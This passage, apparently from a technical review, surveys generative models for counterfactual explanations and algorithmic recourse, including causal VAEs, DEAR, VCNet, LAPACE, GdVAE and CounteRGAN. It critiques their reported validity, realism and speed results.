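This approach requires someone to know the causal equations. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that without the true equations, no amount of data can generally guarantee recourse if the action affects other features. They construct two causal models that produce identical data, even in randomised experiments. For the same person and action, one model predicts that a third feature will be 0 and the other predicts its highest possible value.

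Their fallback needs only a diagram of which features cause which. A conditional VAE learns the distribution of each affected feature given its causes, and the method estimates an action's average effect on similar people. The VAE does less here than in the systems described so far, because people specify the direction of cause and effect and the VAE estimates only the size of the effects. An action passes only if the classifier's expected score exceeds 0.5 by a margin that can grow with the uncertainty of the outcome. For example, if the margin is one standard deviation of 0.15, an action with an expected score of 0.6 fails because the threshold is 0.65.

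### Learning the relations from data

For many datasets nobody can supply even the diagram. Xiang and Lenskiy (2022), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations by Learned Relations*, let a VAE learn the links between features. Its decoder starts from the equation

$$x=A^\top x+z,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=(I-A^\top)^{-1}z,$$

and passes the result through a further network. The matrix $A$ holds the learned links. If it gives savings a weight of 0.3 on salary, raising the salary entry of the code by 10,000 raises savings by 3,000 before the final network. Another network then learns how to shift a person's code so that the classifier's decision changes. A discriminator, borrowed from GANs, keeps the shifted codes similar to real ones.

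Xiang and Lenskiy compared this with their own implementations of the base VAE of Mahajan and colleagues and the VAE with feedback. For the VAE with feedback, they labelled a tenth of the counterfactuals by hand. The table shows how often related features moved in the expected directions.

| | Plain search | Base VAE | VAE with feedback | Learned links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, linear | 51.5% | 74.4% | 77.7% | 93.0% |
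| Artificial data, nonlinear | 55.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% | 84.4% |
| Sangiovese grapes | 30.5% | 63.0% | 67.2% | 99.7% |
| Diabetes patients | – | 58.2% | 61.0% | 88.4% |

The base VAE does better than the plain search, so ordinary learned correlations help. Feedback adds at most about four points. The learned links add far more, though Xiang and Lenskiy report the figure for diabetes patients as about 74 per cent in their text and 88.4 per cent in their table.

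However, a high score is not always a good sign. The diabetes test checks whether blood pressure and body mass index rise or fall together, but their correlation among the patients is only 0.27. If both followed a normal distribution, the patient with the higher blood pressure would also have the higher body mass index in about 59 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, since $\tfrac12+\arcsin(0.27)/\pi\approx0.59$. The base VAE's score of 58.2 per cent is close to that. A generator that moves the two features together in 88 per cent of cases makes the link look much stronger than it is.

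Age is a clearer example of how correlations can mislead the generator. One counterfactual for a 26-year-old with diabetes lowers her glucose from 134 to 73, her insulin from 145 to 106, and her age to 18. Younger people in the data have diabetes less often, so the generator associates youth with health. Xiang and Lenskiy had added a penalty against lowering age, but nearly a third of their counterfactuals still lowered it.

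*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, September 2026) combines written rules with learned links. It keeps the rule on age and education and uses the PC algorithm to propose a causal diagram. The algorithm tests which features remain related after accounting for the others, and infers the direction of some links. Training then encourages linked features to vary together and unlinked ones to vary independently.

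The second half of that penalty can do harm. If salary affects savings and savings affect a credit score, salary and credit score should rise together even though the diagram has no direct link between them. A training penalty can also only make violations rarer, as the example of the 18-year-old patient shows, although Markou and colleagues describe their counterfactuals as guaranteed to be feasible.

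### Separating direct from indirect changes

A counterfactual from a VAE usually lists all changes side by side. The reader can't see which ones to carry out and which should follow by themselves. Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci (2022), in *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making*, separate the two with a method called DEAR. It picks a feature $x_S$ for the person to act on, encodes the rest of the record in a code $v$, and searches for a change $\delta$ to that one feature:

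$$x_{\text{cf}}=G(v,\,x_S+\delta).$$

The change $\delta$ is the direct effect, and any changes the decoder $G$ makes to the other features are the indirect effect. The training loss penalises reconstruction error and any dependence of the indirect effect on $v$. It has no term that pulls codes towards a prior, so the model is a conditional autoencoder, not a VAE.

If the penalty works perfectly, the decoder has the form $G(v,x_S)=a(v)+b(x_S)$, and changing $x_S$ by $\delta$ changes the other features by $b(x_S+\delta)-b(x_S)$. This matches the causal formula of Karimi and colleagues, except that $b$ describes what is associated with $x_S$ in the data, while $m_i$ describes what $x_S$ causes.

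On census records with a logistic regression classifier, DEAR found recourse for everyone, C-CHVAE for 54 per cent of people and REVISE for 35 per cent. With a neural network, all three succeeded every time. DEAR's median cost was up to about half that of the methods that search a latent space. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that those methods can run out of realistic records before they reach the classifier's boundary. The comparison is not quite fair to C-CHVAE, because the test evidently ran it without its main feature, conditioning on attributes such as race and sex. Its results include changes to those attributes, which conditioning would have made impossible.

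One example compares the advice for a 45-year-old with a low predicted income. REVISE raises the education level from 9 to 11 without changing the age, the same mistake CEM makes with the master's degree. DEAR directly changes only capital losses, lowering them from 60 to 41. As indirect effects, weekly working hours rise from 0 to 24 and the person enters a specialised occupation. Losing less money on investments doesn't cause someone to get a job, though people with those losses may typically have such jobs.

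Even when one feature causally affects another, the effect may depend on the action taken. Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that a person can earn more through a promotion or by changing employers. Time in the current job keeps growing after a promotion but restarts from zero with a new employer, which may count against a loan application. A decoder given only the higher income must produce the same output for both. The researchers warn against mistaking DEAR's output for causal recourse and call for studies with people.

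### Whether people can follow the advice

A search of preprints posted since June 2024 found no study in which people tried to carry out recourse recommended by a generative model, though medical or social science journals may contain one. The research with people reviewed in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) covers preferences, satisfaction and trust. It suggests, for instance, that users are more satisfied when they can rank the features they would rather change.

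In a computational study, Budde and colleagues tested what happens when recourse respects personal limits. They used a causal model and let each person rule out changes to some features and rate the difficulty of changing others. Ruling features out made the recommendations markedly less realistic and less likely to change the decision. Difficulty ratings had a smaller effect, but the method still recommended changing some of the features that people least wanted to change. A success rate from a test without personal limits, such as DEAR's 100 per cent, is therefore probably too high for real applicants. Budde and colleagues also found that leaving out these limits can hide differences between social groups in how difficult recourse is.

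People who can follow the advice may still not get the intended result. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) simulates people who carry out recommendations imprecisely. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) lists other assumptions that can fail, including that the classifier stays the same and that only the person's own actions change anything. For example, a bank could replace its classifier during the five years an applicant spends on a master's degree.

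*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (May 2026) pointed out that recourse can produce the data this field lacks, which is observations of the same person before and after acting. Even then, the person's other circumstances may have changed in between. Most of these tests use census records that describe each person only once, so a VAE trained on them learns how people differ from one another but has no examples of a person changing.

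## VCNet and LAPACE: VAEs conditioned on the class

A VAE can learn what approved and refused applicants look like even without examples of people changing. If it is conditioned on the decision, it can produce a counterfactual by switching the label, as described in the first section. *VCNet* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2022) builds such a VAE into the classifier, so that a single model returns both a decision and a counterfactual.

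### Training the classifier and the VAE together

VCNet has three parts. Shared layers turn the input $x$ into an intermediate representation $h$. A predictor turns $h$ into a vector $\hat p$ of class probabilities. A conditional VAE takes $h$ and $\hat p$, computes a code $z$, and reconstructs the input from $z$ and $\hat p$. For an example with true label $y$, training minimises

$$\underbrace{-\lambda_1\,\mathbb E_{q(z\mid h,\hat p)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z,\hat p)\bigr]+\lambda_2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid h,\hat p)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)}_{\text{conditional VAE}}\;\underbrace{-\,\lambda_3\log\hat p_y}_{\text{predictor}}.$$

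The first two terms are the conditional VAE's bound, negated and weighted, and the last is the usual classification loss. Gradients from all three update the shared layers.

VCNet is trained only to classify and reconstruct, and no term in its loss involves a counterfactual, so it can be trained with ordinary gradient descent. CounterNet, the earlier system on which Guyomard and colleagues modelled VCNet, also trains a predictor and a generator together, but its objectives conflict and it needs a special training procedure.

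VCNet explains a decision by encoding the input as usual and changing the class probabilities given to the decoder. With two classes, it sets the probability of the other class to 1. With more than two, it swaps the probabilities of the two most probable classes, so (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.3, 0.6, 0.1).

Guyomard and colleagues compared VCNet with CounterNet on six datasets. They also tested a version in which they trained the predictor first and then fitted a conditional VAE to its outputs. The realism score is the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest real example of its new class, divided by the average distance between two examples of that class. Lower scores are better.

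| | Validity, VCNet | Validity, CounterNet | Validity, separate training | Realism score, VCNet | Realism score, CounterNet | Realism score, separate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Online courses | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| HELOC credit | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| School students | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
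| Titanic passengers | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Breast tumours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

Joint training makes a large difference to validity and reduces accuracy only slightly. VCNet was at most two percentage points less accurate than CounterNet. Its counterfactuals were more realistic than CounterNet's on every dataset but further from the original on five of the six. The gap was widest for breast tumours, where the average distance was 5.27 for VCNet and 1.51 for CounterNet. Guyomard and colleagues argue that VCNet is fast because it generates a counterfactual in one pass through the network, but they don't report times.

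A decoder that ignored the code and gave every refused applicant the same typical approved record would do very well on both validity and this realism score, so neither would reveal the problem. Low validity would reveal the opposite problem, a decoder that ignores the label.

### When the decoder ignores the label

During training, the label always matches the input, so the decoder never has to combine a refused applicant's code with the label "approved", which is the step that produces a counterfactual. If the code already contains the class, the decoder can reconstruct the input without using the label, and switching the label barely changes the output.

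The pull towards the prior discourages this, but only weakly. Averaged over the data, the penalty splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x,c)\,\|\,p(z))\bigr]=I(z;c)+I(z;x\mid c)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The first part is the information that the code carries about the class $c$. For two equally common classes it can't exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$, so keeping the class out of the code lowers the total by at most that much. But details that the decoder needs may reveal the class. For example, the exact shape of a mouth also shows whether the person is smiling.

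Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Information Factorization*, ran into this problem when they tried to remove smiles from photographs of faces. They used conditional VAEs with a discriminator added to sharpen the images. Their remedy is an extra network $A$ that tries to predict the label from the code, while the encoder $E$ learns to make it fail:

$$\min_A\max_E\;\ell\bigl(A(E(x)),y\bigr).$$

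An independent classifier then checked how many of the altered faces had stopped smiling.

| | Reconstruction error | No longer smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conditional model | 0.011 | 22% |
| New model without the extra network | 0.013 | 28% |
| New model with the extra network | 0.011 | 98% |
| The same with a stronger pull towards the prior | 0.020 | 100% |

The first two models reconstruct faces about as well as the third, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence that the label works. Creswell and colleagues set the weight on the distance from the prior to 0.005 in the first three models to get sharp reconstructions. At that weight, keeping the smile out of the code lowers the loss by at most 0.0035.

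The extra penalty doesn't always help this much. *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) reports little difference between a conditional VAE with such a penalty and one without it. The benefit presumably depends on how much information about the class the code contains without the penalty.

*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) adds that the label may control a decoder's output when the code is random but have no effect when the code comes from a real image, so good random samples don't guarantee good counterfactuals. To fix this, the paper adds a second round of training on images with switched labels. Separate networks predict the label of each altered image, and the decoder is trained to make the new label recognisable without reconstructing real images any worse. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) used the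 same step because the condition had not affected the model's output on some datasets.

A simpler remedy for leakage is a stronger pull towards the prior. On handwritten digits, tripling the weight of this pull in an older model raised the share of altered images that showed the requested digit from 83 to 98 per cent. But leakage may not have been the main fault, because before the change random codes also produced the requested digit only 83 per cent of the time. The stronger pull also raised the average error in the altered images' brightness from 10.4 to 15.1.

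VCNet has no extra network of this kind. Guyomard and colleagues want the shared representation $h$ to be as independent of the class as possible, but $h$ must contain information about the class because the predictor computes the class from it. Only the step from $h$ to the code can remove that information, and VCNet's high validity suggests that it mostly does.

### What is left of the individual

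A latent code that contains no class information can still describe where a person stands within their class. Suppose refused applicants earn 30,000 euros on average with a standard deviation of 5,000, and approved applicants earn 60,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000. Someone who earns 35,000 is one standard deviation above the refused average. Decoding the same code as approved gives an income one standard deviation above the approved average, or 70,000. Someone who earns 25,000 is one standard deviation below the refused average, so their counterfactual income is 50,000. The applicant who was closer to approval is therefore advised to seek the larger raise, 35,000 instead of 25,000.

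This helps explain why VCNet's counterfactuals are realistic but distant. The method looks for the applicant's counterpart in the other class, and even the nearest approved applicant may be quite different.

Which counterpart an applicant gets is also partly a matter of luck. If the encoder reversed the sign of the code for approved applicants and the decoder reversed it back, the reconstruction and the penalty would stay the same, but the person earning 35,000 would get a counterfactual income of 50,000. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* makes the general point that different codes can fit the same data equally well. In practice, the classes share one network, which favours codes that have similar meanings in each class. For instance, VCNet's altered digits often keep the slant of the original.

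Guyomard and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three classes. They added random shifts to each code before decoding it with another label. If the original code leads to the closest counterfactual, any shift should move the counterfactual farther from the input. This happened for two of the three pairs of classes they show, but for the third pair, shifting the code brought the counterfactual closer.

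If the code carries too little information about the person, the decoder relies on the label and returns a typical member of the target class. Pulling the code towards the prior reduces this information, so a weight on that term large enough to keep the class out of the code can also remove the person's individual features.

### LAPACE: a path to each of several centres

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025) present LAPACE in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*. LAPACE does not need a latent code free of class information. Each class has its own regions of the latent space, and the decoder receives only the code, so changing the class requires moving the code.

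Each class $y$ has a set $C_y$ of normal distributions, five per class in the main experiments. The VAE assumes that a record arises as follows:

$$p(k\mid y)=\frac{1}{|C_y|}\;\text{ for }k\in C_y,\qquad p(z\mid k)=\mathcal N(\mu_k,\sigma_k^2),\qquad x\sim p(x\mid z).$$

The training objective has the same three parts as C-CHVAE's, but here each centre $\mu_k$ belongs to a particular class. The labels are the classifier's predictions, so the VAE learns how the classifier divides the data. After training, each centre should decode to a typical member of its class.

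For a refused applicant with code $z_0$, LAPACE draws a straight line to each centre of the approved class,

$$z_\tau=(1-\tau)\,z_0+\tau\mu_k,\qquad 0\le\tau\le1,$$

decodes points along it, and runs the classifier on each. Every approved point is a counterfactual. The first one is close to the applicant and the last one is the decoded centre, so the applicant can choose between a smaller change and a more typical profile. The search needs no gradients.

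Jiang and colleagues tested LAPACE on two numerical datasets, HELOC and wine quality, and two that also have categorical features, census income and criminal reoffending. They explained a random forest and a neural network on each. The classifier assigned every decoded centre its intended class. LAPACE's counterfactuals were the most realistic on all four datasets as measured by the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and higher values mark outliers. On HELOC and wine quality, points along the whole path scored near 1, and the centres often scored below 1.

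The VAE did less well in another of their tests. They trained new classifiers on records generated by the VAE and measured how well these predicted the original classifier's decisions on real records. Compared with training on real records, accuracy fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on the numerical datasets, by 6 to 8 on reoffending and by about 13 on census income. The VAE evidently misses relations between categories that the outlier factor doesn't detect.

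Diversity is the average distance between the counterfactuals that one person receives. LAPACE's counterfactuals were more diverse than those of two rival methods on the datasets with categorical features, but less diverse on the numerical datasets.

Jiang and colleagues tested LAPACE with five random constraints per person, such as a limit on one feature or a rule that one feature must exceed another. For every person, at least one point on the path met all five constraints and kept the target decision, while two versions of a rival method did so for 74 to 100 per cent of people. LAPACE can correct the code by gradient descent until the record obeys the constraints, but overwriting the offending values also succeeded every time. The test therefore doesn't show that the correction is needed, though overwriting could make a record less realistic.

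Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space*, had already used straight paths with a single centre per class. A single centre gives everyone the same destination, even if approved applicants fall into several distinct groups. But their method keeps more of the individual, because it splits the code in two. One part, $z$, carries the class and moves towards the target centre $\mu_1$. The other part, $u$, stays fixed, and an adversarial classifier like that of Creswell and colleagues removes the class from it:

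$$x_\alpha=G\bigl((1-\alpha)z+\alpha\mu_1,\;u\bigr).$$

When VCNet turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, it keeps the tilt and thickness of the strokes, whereas the end of a LAPACE path keeps nothing of the original input.

Zhao and colleagues generated each counterfactual in 0.007 to 0.008 seconds, not counting training, compared with 1.6 to 3.6 seconds for gradient search in a VAE. Their validity was 89.5 to 92.1 per cent. It probably fell short of 100 partly because the stopping rule accepts any score close enough to 0.5, including scores slightly below it.

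### Advice that survives a new classifier

Banks retrain their classifiers, and a counterfactual that worked with the old one may fail with the new one. A counterfactual is robust to model changes if it keeps the target decision after retraining. Those that barely cross the decision boundary are the least robust. In the loan example from the first section, the bank lends at a score of 0.70 or above. Suppose retraining shifts applicants' scores up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.02. An applicant who has reached exactly 0.70 has a 50 per cent chance of approval after retraining. One more year in work raises the score to 0.74 and the chance to about 98 per cent.

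Jiang and colleagues retrained each classifier 20 times on different selections of the data. LAPACE's counterfactuals were more robust the further along the path they lay, and the decoded centres kept their class after every retraining.

That perfect score is based on only five records checked against 20 classifiers, however many applicants there are, because everyone who wants the same decision from the same classifier gets the same five centres. The retrained classifiers also learned from the same body of data. The boundary could move much further if a bank changed its lending policy or started to serve different customers.

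The identical centres also make LAPACE perfectly robust to small changes in the input, which Jiang and colleagues count as a strength. Two nearly identical applicants shouldn't receive very different advice, but here even completely different applicants receive the same advice. Earlier points on the path are more personal and less robust, so the applicant has to give up some robustness to get more personal advice.

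### When the explainer is part of the classifier

In VCNet, the predictor and the VAE share layers, but the predictor doesn't use the counterfactual to reach its decision, as Guyomard and colleagues acknowledge. The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE), an image classifier by Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, ties the two more closely. Each class has one prototype in the latent space, and the classifier compares an image's code with the prototypes. For two classes with equal spread, the log-odds of the target class are a linear function $s(z)=w^\top z+b$. The closest code with any desired log-odds $\delta$ then has an exact formula:

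$$z_{\text{cf}}=z+\frac{\delta-s(z)}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

In an invented example with two-dimensional codes, the prototypes are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1, and the second belongs to the target class. This gives $s(z)=2z_1$. An image with the code (−1.5, 0.8) has a probability of about 5 per cent for the target class. A probability of 80 per cent corresponds to $\delta=\log 4\approx1.39$, for which the formula gives (0.69, 0.8). The second coordinate, which doesn't affect the decision, stays the same. GdVAE can also move the code straight towards the target prototype until it reaches 80 per cent. This gives (0.69, 0.10), which loses most of the information about the image held in the second coordinate.

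The same loss appears in real images. When Haselhoff and colleagues changed whether faces were smiling, moving towards the prototype gave an FID of 129, compared with 86 for the closest code. It also produced about six times the squared change in the pixels, and the resulting faces were blurred and tended to look alike.

The prototypes are more useful to an auditor than the closest-code counterfactuals. The prototype of a smiling face looked female, which suggested a bias that those counterfactuals hadn't revealed. The classifier was slightly less accurate for men (89.9 per cent) than for women (91.1 per cent), though the difference is no larger than the variation between training runs.

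The formula is exact only for codes, because the classifier has to encode the decoded image again and may then reach a different probability. Haselhoff and colleagues added a training penalty for such differences. On the smiling task, the correlation between requested and actual probabilities was still about 0.82 for the closest codes.

Building the explainer into the classifier can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, GdVAE scored 65 per cent, while a similar network with a separate classifier scored 69. Barbera and Passerini, in *Interpretable and Efficient Counterfactual Generation with Disentangled Variational Autoencoders*, also classify from the latent space, but they split the code as Zhao and colleagues do, so the counterfactual can keep features that don't depend on the class.

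Joint training doesn't make a counterfactual faithful to the classifier. The VAE has to reconstruct every feature, so switching the label can change features the classifier never uses.

The first version of VCNet could also change immutable features, which a person can't change. *Generating Efficiently Realistic Counterfactual Explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an extension called ImmutableVCNet. C-CHVAE handles immutable features by conditioning on them.

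The main limitation of VCNet and GdVAE, which CLARITY shares, is that they cannot explain a classifier that a bank or hospital already uses. The separately trained version of VCNet can, but its validity fell to between 38 and 84 per cent. LAPACE and the method of Zhao and colleagues are better suited to existing classifiers, since they need only the classifier's outputs and the data.

Class-conditional VAEs have to learn from the labels that a particular classifier assigns. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *LeapFactual* that class-conditional generators need careful design to keep the condition from getting lost, and that they need retraining for every new classifier, which takes a lot of computation. REVISE's VAE avoids the retraining because it learns without labels.

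## CounteRGAN: a GAN that generates only the change

*CounteRGAN* (Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues, 2021) avoids reconstruction error by keeping the original input and generating only what to add to it. If the generator outputs zeros, the input is unchanged. The method also needs no GAN inversion, because the generator starts from the input itself rather than a latent code.

### A generator of residuals

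Nemirovsky and colleagues call the generator's output $G(x)$ a residual, and the counterfactual is the sum $x+G(x)$. A discriminator $D$ judges whether the sum looks real, and the fixed classifier gives it a probability $f_{y'}$ of belonging to the target class. Training solves

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb E\bigl[\log D(x)\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[\log\bigl(1-D(x+G(x))\bigr)\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[\log\bigl(1-f_{y'}(x+G(x))\bigr)\bigr]+\alpha\,\mathbb E\|G(x)\|_1+\beta\,\mathbb E\|G(x)\|_2^2 .$$

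The two terms with $D$ form the usual GAN objective. The term with $f_{y'}$ falls as the classifier assigns a higher probability to the target class, and the penalties weighted by $\alpha$ and $\beta$ keep the residual small. Without the classifier term, the generator could satisfy the other terms by outputting zeros, since unaltered data already look real.

In this formula the discriminator compares counterfactuals with the whole dataset, not with the target class. A counterfactual can therefore pass as real and still be an outlier in its new class, like the house with too many bedrooms in the first section. Realism and validity also conflict. Suppose the generator turned every handwritten digit into a perfect 4. Fours make up a tenth of the real images but would make up all of the generated ones, so the best possible discriminator would give each perfect 4 a probability of only $1/(1+10)\approx0.09$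 of being real. Training would then push some outputs back towards other digits. *Actionable Recourse via GANs for Mobile Health* (Chien, Guitart and colleagues, 2022) removed this conflict by taking the discriminator's real examples only from the target class.

### Classifiers without gradients

The classifier term needs gradients, which a decision tree doesn't have and a company may not share. For such cases Nemirovsky and colleagues drop the term and weight each real example by its score for the target class:

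$$\min_G\max_D\;\frac{\sum_i f_{y'}(x_i)\log D(x_i)}{\sum_i f_{y'}(x_i)}+\frac1N\sum_i\log\bigl(1-D(x_i+G(x_i))\bigr)+\text{penalties}.$$

The discriminator now learns mostly from examples that the classifier places in the target class. Nemirovsky and colleagues prove that, with an ideal discriminator and a flexible enough generator, the counterfactuals end up with the distribution

$$p^*(x)\;\propto\;f_{y'}(x)\,p_{\text{data}}(x).$$

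The proof leaves out the penalties on the residual, and even its ideal result doesn't make every counterfactual valid. If the classifier gives half of the records a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, a tenth of the counterfactuals will resemble the low-scoring records. *Flexible Counterfactual Explanations with Generative Models* (Hellemans, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the idea by using only records that the classifier has already placed in the target class, so a file of past predictions is enough.

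### Tests on digits, patients and arrests

Nemirovsky and colleagues compared CounteRGAN with the plain search of Wachter and colleagues, the prototype search of Van Looveren and Klaise, and a plain GAN that takes the input and generates a complete counterfactual. They used 10,000 test images of digits, which each method had to turn into fours, and two tabular datasets. One dataset describes patients who may have diabetes, and the other, COMPAS, records arrests in Florida and whether the person reoffended within two years.

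The table gives the results for classifiers with known gradients. The gain is the average rise in the target class's score. The realism score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on real data, and the size of the change is the sum of the absolute changes. Lower is better for both.

| | Gain | Realism score | Size of change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, plain search | 0.83 | 4.56 | 20.6 | 4.1 s |
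| Digits, prototype search | 0.43 | 4.58 | 54.2 | 5.4 s |
| Digits, plain GAN | 0.69 | 4.50 | 152.0 | 0.013 s |
| Digits, CounteRGAN | 0.80 | 3.95 | 79.5 | 0.013 s |
| Diabetes, plain search | 0.15 | 2.20 | 1.64 | 1.2 s |
| Diabetes, prototype search | 0.13 | 2.03 | 1.14 | 3.2 s |
| Diabetes, plain GAN | 0.15 | 3.33 | 9.46 | 0.002 s |
| Diabetes, CounteRGAN | 0.33 | 1.79 | 6.91 | 0.002 s |
| Arrests, plain search | 0.38 | 1.60 | 2.07 | 1.7 s |
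| Arrests, prototype search | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 3.3 s |
| Arrests, plain GAN | 0.29 | 0.57 | 7.32 | 0.001 s |
| Arrests, CounteRGAN | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.001 s |

CounteRGAN did best on digits and diabetes, where its realism scores are close to those of real data (3.89 and 1.84), but it needed about four times as much change as the plain search. Nemirovsky and colleagues use the size of the change as a proxy for actionability and conclude that CounteRGAN matches or exceeds other methods on actionability. The results on these two datasets don't support that conclusion.

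The results also include no validity rate. A gain of 0.07 on the arrests data is small. Someone who starts at 0.36 would reach 0.43, short of the 0.5 needed for a favourable prediction. When the methods had no access to gradients, CounteRGAN lost its lead in realism on digits, scoring 4.37 against 3.94 for the plain search and 3.58 for the prototype search (lower is better), though its gain was about twice theirs.

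The realism score has its own biases. It doesn't account for the target class, so a method that barely alters the input scores about as well as real data, which helps the prototype search on the arrests data. Typical records also score better because they are easier to reconstruct. The plain GAN scored 0.57 on arrests, better than the 0.87 of real records, although it changed people's records far more than any other method did. If the score favours one method by design, it is probably the prototype search, which itself uses an autoencoder's latent space. CounteRGAN never trains against an autoencoder, so its result on digits is fairly convincing. The diabetes scores are less informative, because random noise scores 2.44 there, not far from the 1.84 of real patients.

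### The speed of a single pass

In the three experiments, CounteRGAN generated each counterfactual in a single pass, roughly 300 to 9,000 times faster than the searches. But the abstract of the conference version, *CounteRGAN* (2022), gives a speedup of 2 to 7 orders of magnitude.

The upper end of the speedup range rests on what looks like an arithmetic error. The 2021 version lists about 4.1 million seconds for the plain search on all 10,000 digits, but at 4.1 seconds per image the total should be 41,000 seconds. The other search times for the full set of digits are also 100 or 1,000 times too long. With corrected totals, CounteRGAN's 45 seconds is about 900 to 6,700 times faster. Larger speedups are possible, though. Chien and colleagues measured 0.0005 seconds per person against 132 for a gradient search on a survival forest, a set of decision trees that predicts how long something lasts.

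None of these times include training. Zhou, Islam and colleagues reported in *SCGAN* that CounteRGAN took about 390 times as long to produce 250 counterfactuals on the diabetes data as DiCE, a search method that finds several different counterfactuals for each input. Their total evidently includes training. On breast cancer data with more than 500 features, CounteRGAN was faster, and DiCE found nothing within an hour. One-pass generation therefore saves time when there are many people to advise or many features to search.

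Other generators can also produce whole batches of counterfactuals in one pass. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues, 2021) does this with either a GAN or an autoencoder. *DiCoFlex* (Furman, Movsum-zada and colleagues, 2025) uses normalizing flows, which compute the probability of a record exactly.

### The same change for everyone

A discriminator that processes one example at a time can't detect when the generator keeps producing the same one. A plain GAN may therefore return the same convincing 4 for every input, because that image scores well with both the discriminator and the classifier. In the digit experiment, for example, the plain GAN turned a 7 and a 9 into the same image.

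Residuals make this kind of mode collapse harder. To return the same image every time, the generator would have to produce a different residual for each input, and the penalties discourage large residuals. But it can still add the same residual to every input. Suppose approved applicants earn 20,000 euros more than refused ones and are otherwise alike. Adding 20,000 euros to every refused applicant's income then reproduces the approved group exactly, so a discriminator trained on approved applicants cannot distinguish the two. An applicant who needed only 2,000 euros more would still be advised to earn 20,000 more.

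Nemirovsky and colleagues don't measure how varied their residuals are. Zhou and colleagues found that CounteRGAN's diabetes counterfactuals covered a narrower range of body mass index than their own method's. Their method randomly switches off most of the discriminator's neurons during training and rewards distance between counterfactuals. Hellemans and colleagues show the discriminator ten records at once, so that it can detect repetition. They also use a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator still gives the generator a useful gradient when it can easily tell real from generated data. Some loss of diversity remained. A stricter penalty on the size of the change reduced that loss but also lowered validity.

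### A discriminator that misses too much

A GAN doesn't improve steadily during training, so researchers have to decide when to stop. Chien and colleagues kept versions of the generator for which the discriminator was right at most 55 per cent of the time, and took this low accuracy as a sign that the generated data were realistic. But a poor discriminator is right only about half the time even when the data are unrealistic.

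Without the discriminator, the classifier term and the penalties amount to the objective of an adversarial attack. Only the discriminator keeps out changes that mean nothing to a person. If it is too small or too poorly trained to detect faint noise, adding noise may be the way to reach the target class with the lowest penalty. Nemirovsky and colleagues show no such failure in CounteRGAN, and the fours they print are convincing. But the risk follows from the design of the loss, and a large gain in the target score would not reveal it.

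### Fractions in categorical columns

The generator outputs continuous values, but many columns in a table are discrete. Nemirovsky and colleagues give each category its own column of zeros and ones, let the generator change these columns like any others, and then round the resulting values to 0 or 1.

In an invented example, a bank starts each applicant's score at 0.70, adds 0.20 for an employee or 0.10 for a self-employed person, and subtracts 0.10 for each open loan. It lends if the score is at least 0.50. For an unemployed applicant with three loans, the GAN generates a residual of (+0.4, +0.3, −0.7) on the three employment columns and −0.4 on the number of loans.

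| | Employee | Self-employed | Unemployed | Loans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |
| With the residual | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.55 |
| Each column rounded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.40 |
| Largest category kept | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.60 |

The bank would approve the fractional record, but no real person could have it. Rounding each column produces a person with no employment status and the original score. Keeping only the largest category produces a possible record that the bank would approve, but the applicant would have to find a job, which is a much bigger change than the one in the residual.

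Rounding caused no visible contradiction in the one arrest record that Nemirovsky and colleagues print. When Zhou and colleagues ran CounteRGAN without this rounding, they got fractional values in categorical columns. Such values can also disrupt training. Real records never contain them, so a good discriminator can reject generated records for that reason alone, and the generator then learns little about anything else.

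### Realistic is not the same as actionable

Nemirovsky and colleagues point out that a realistic counterfactual may require changes that a person cannot make, and that changes the person can make may produce a very unusual record.

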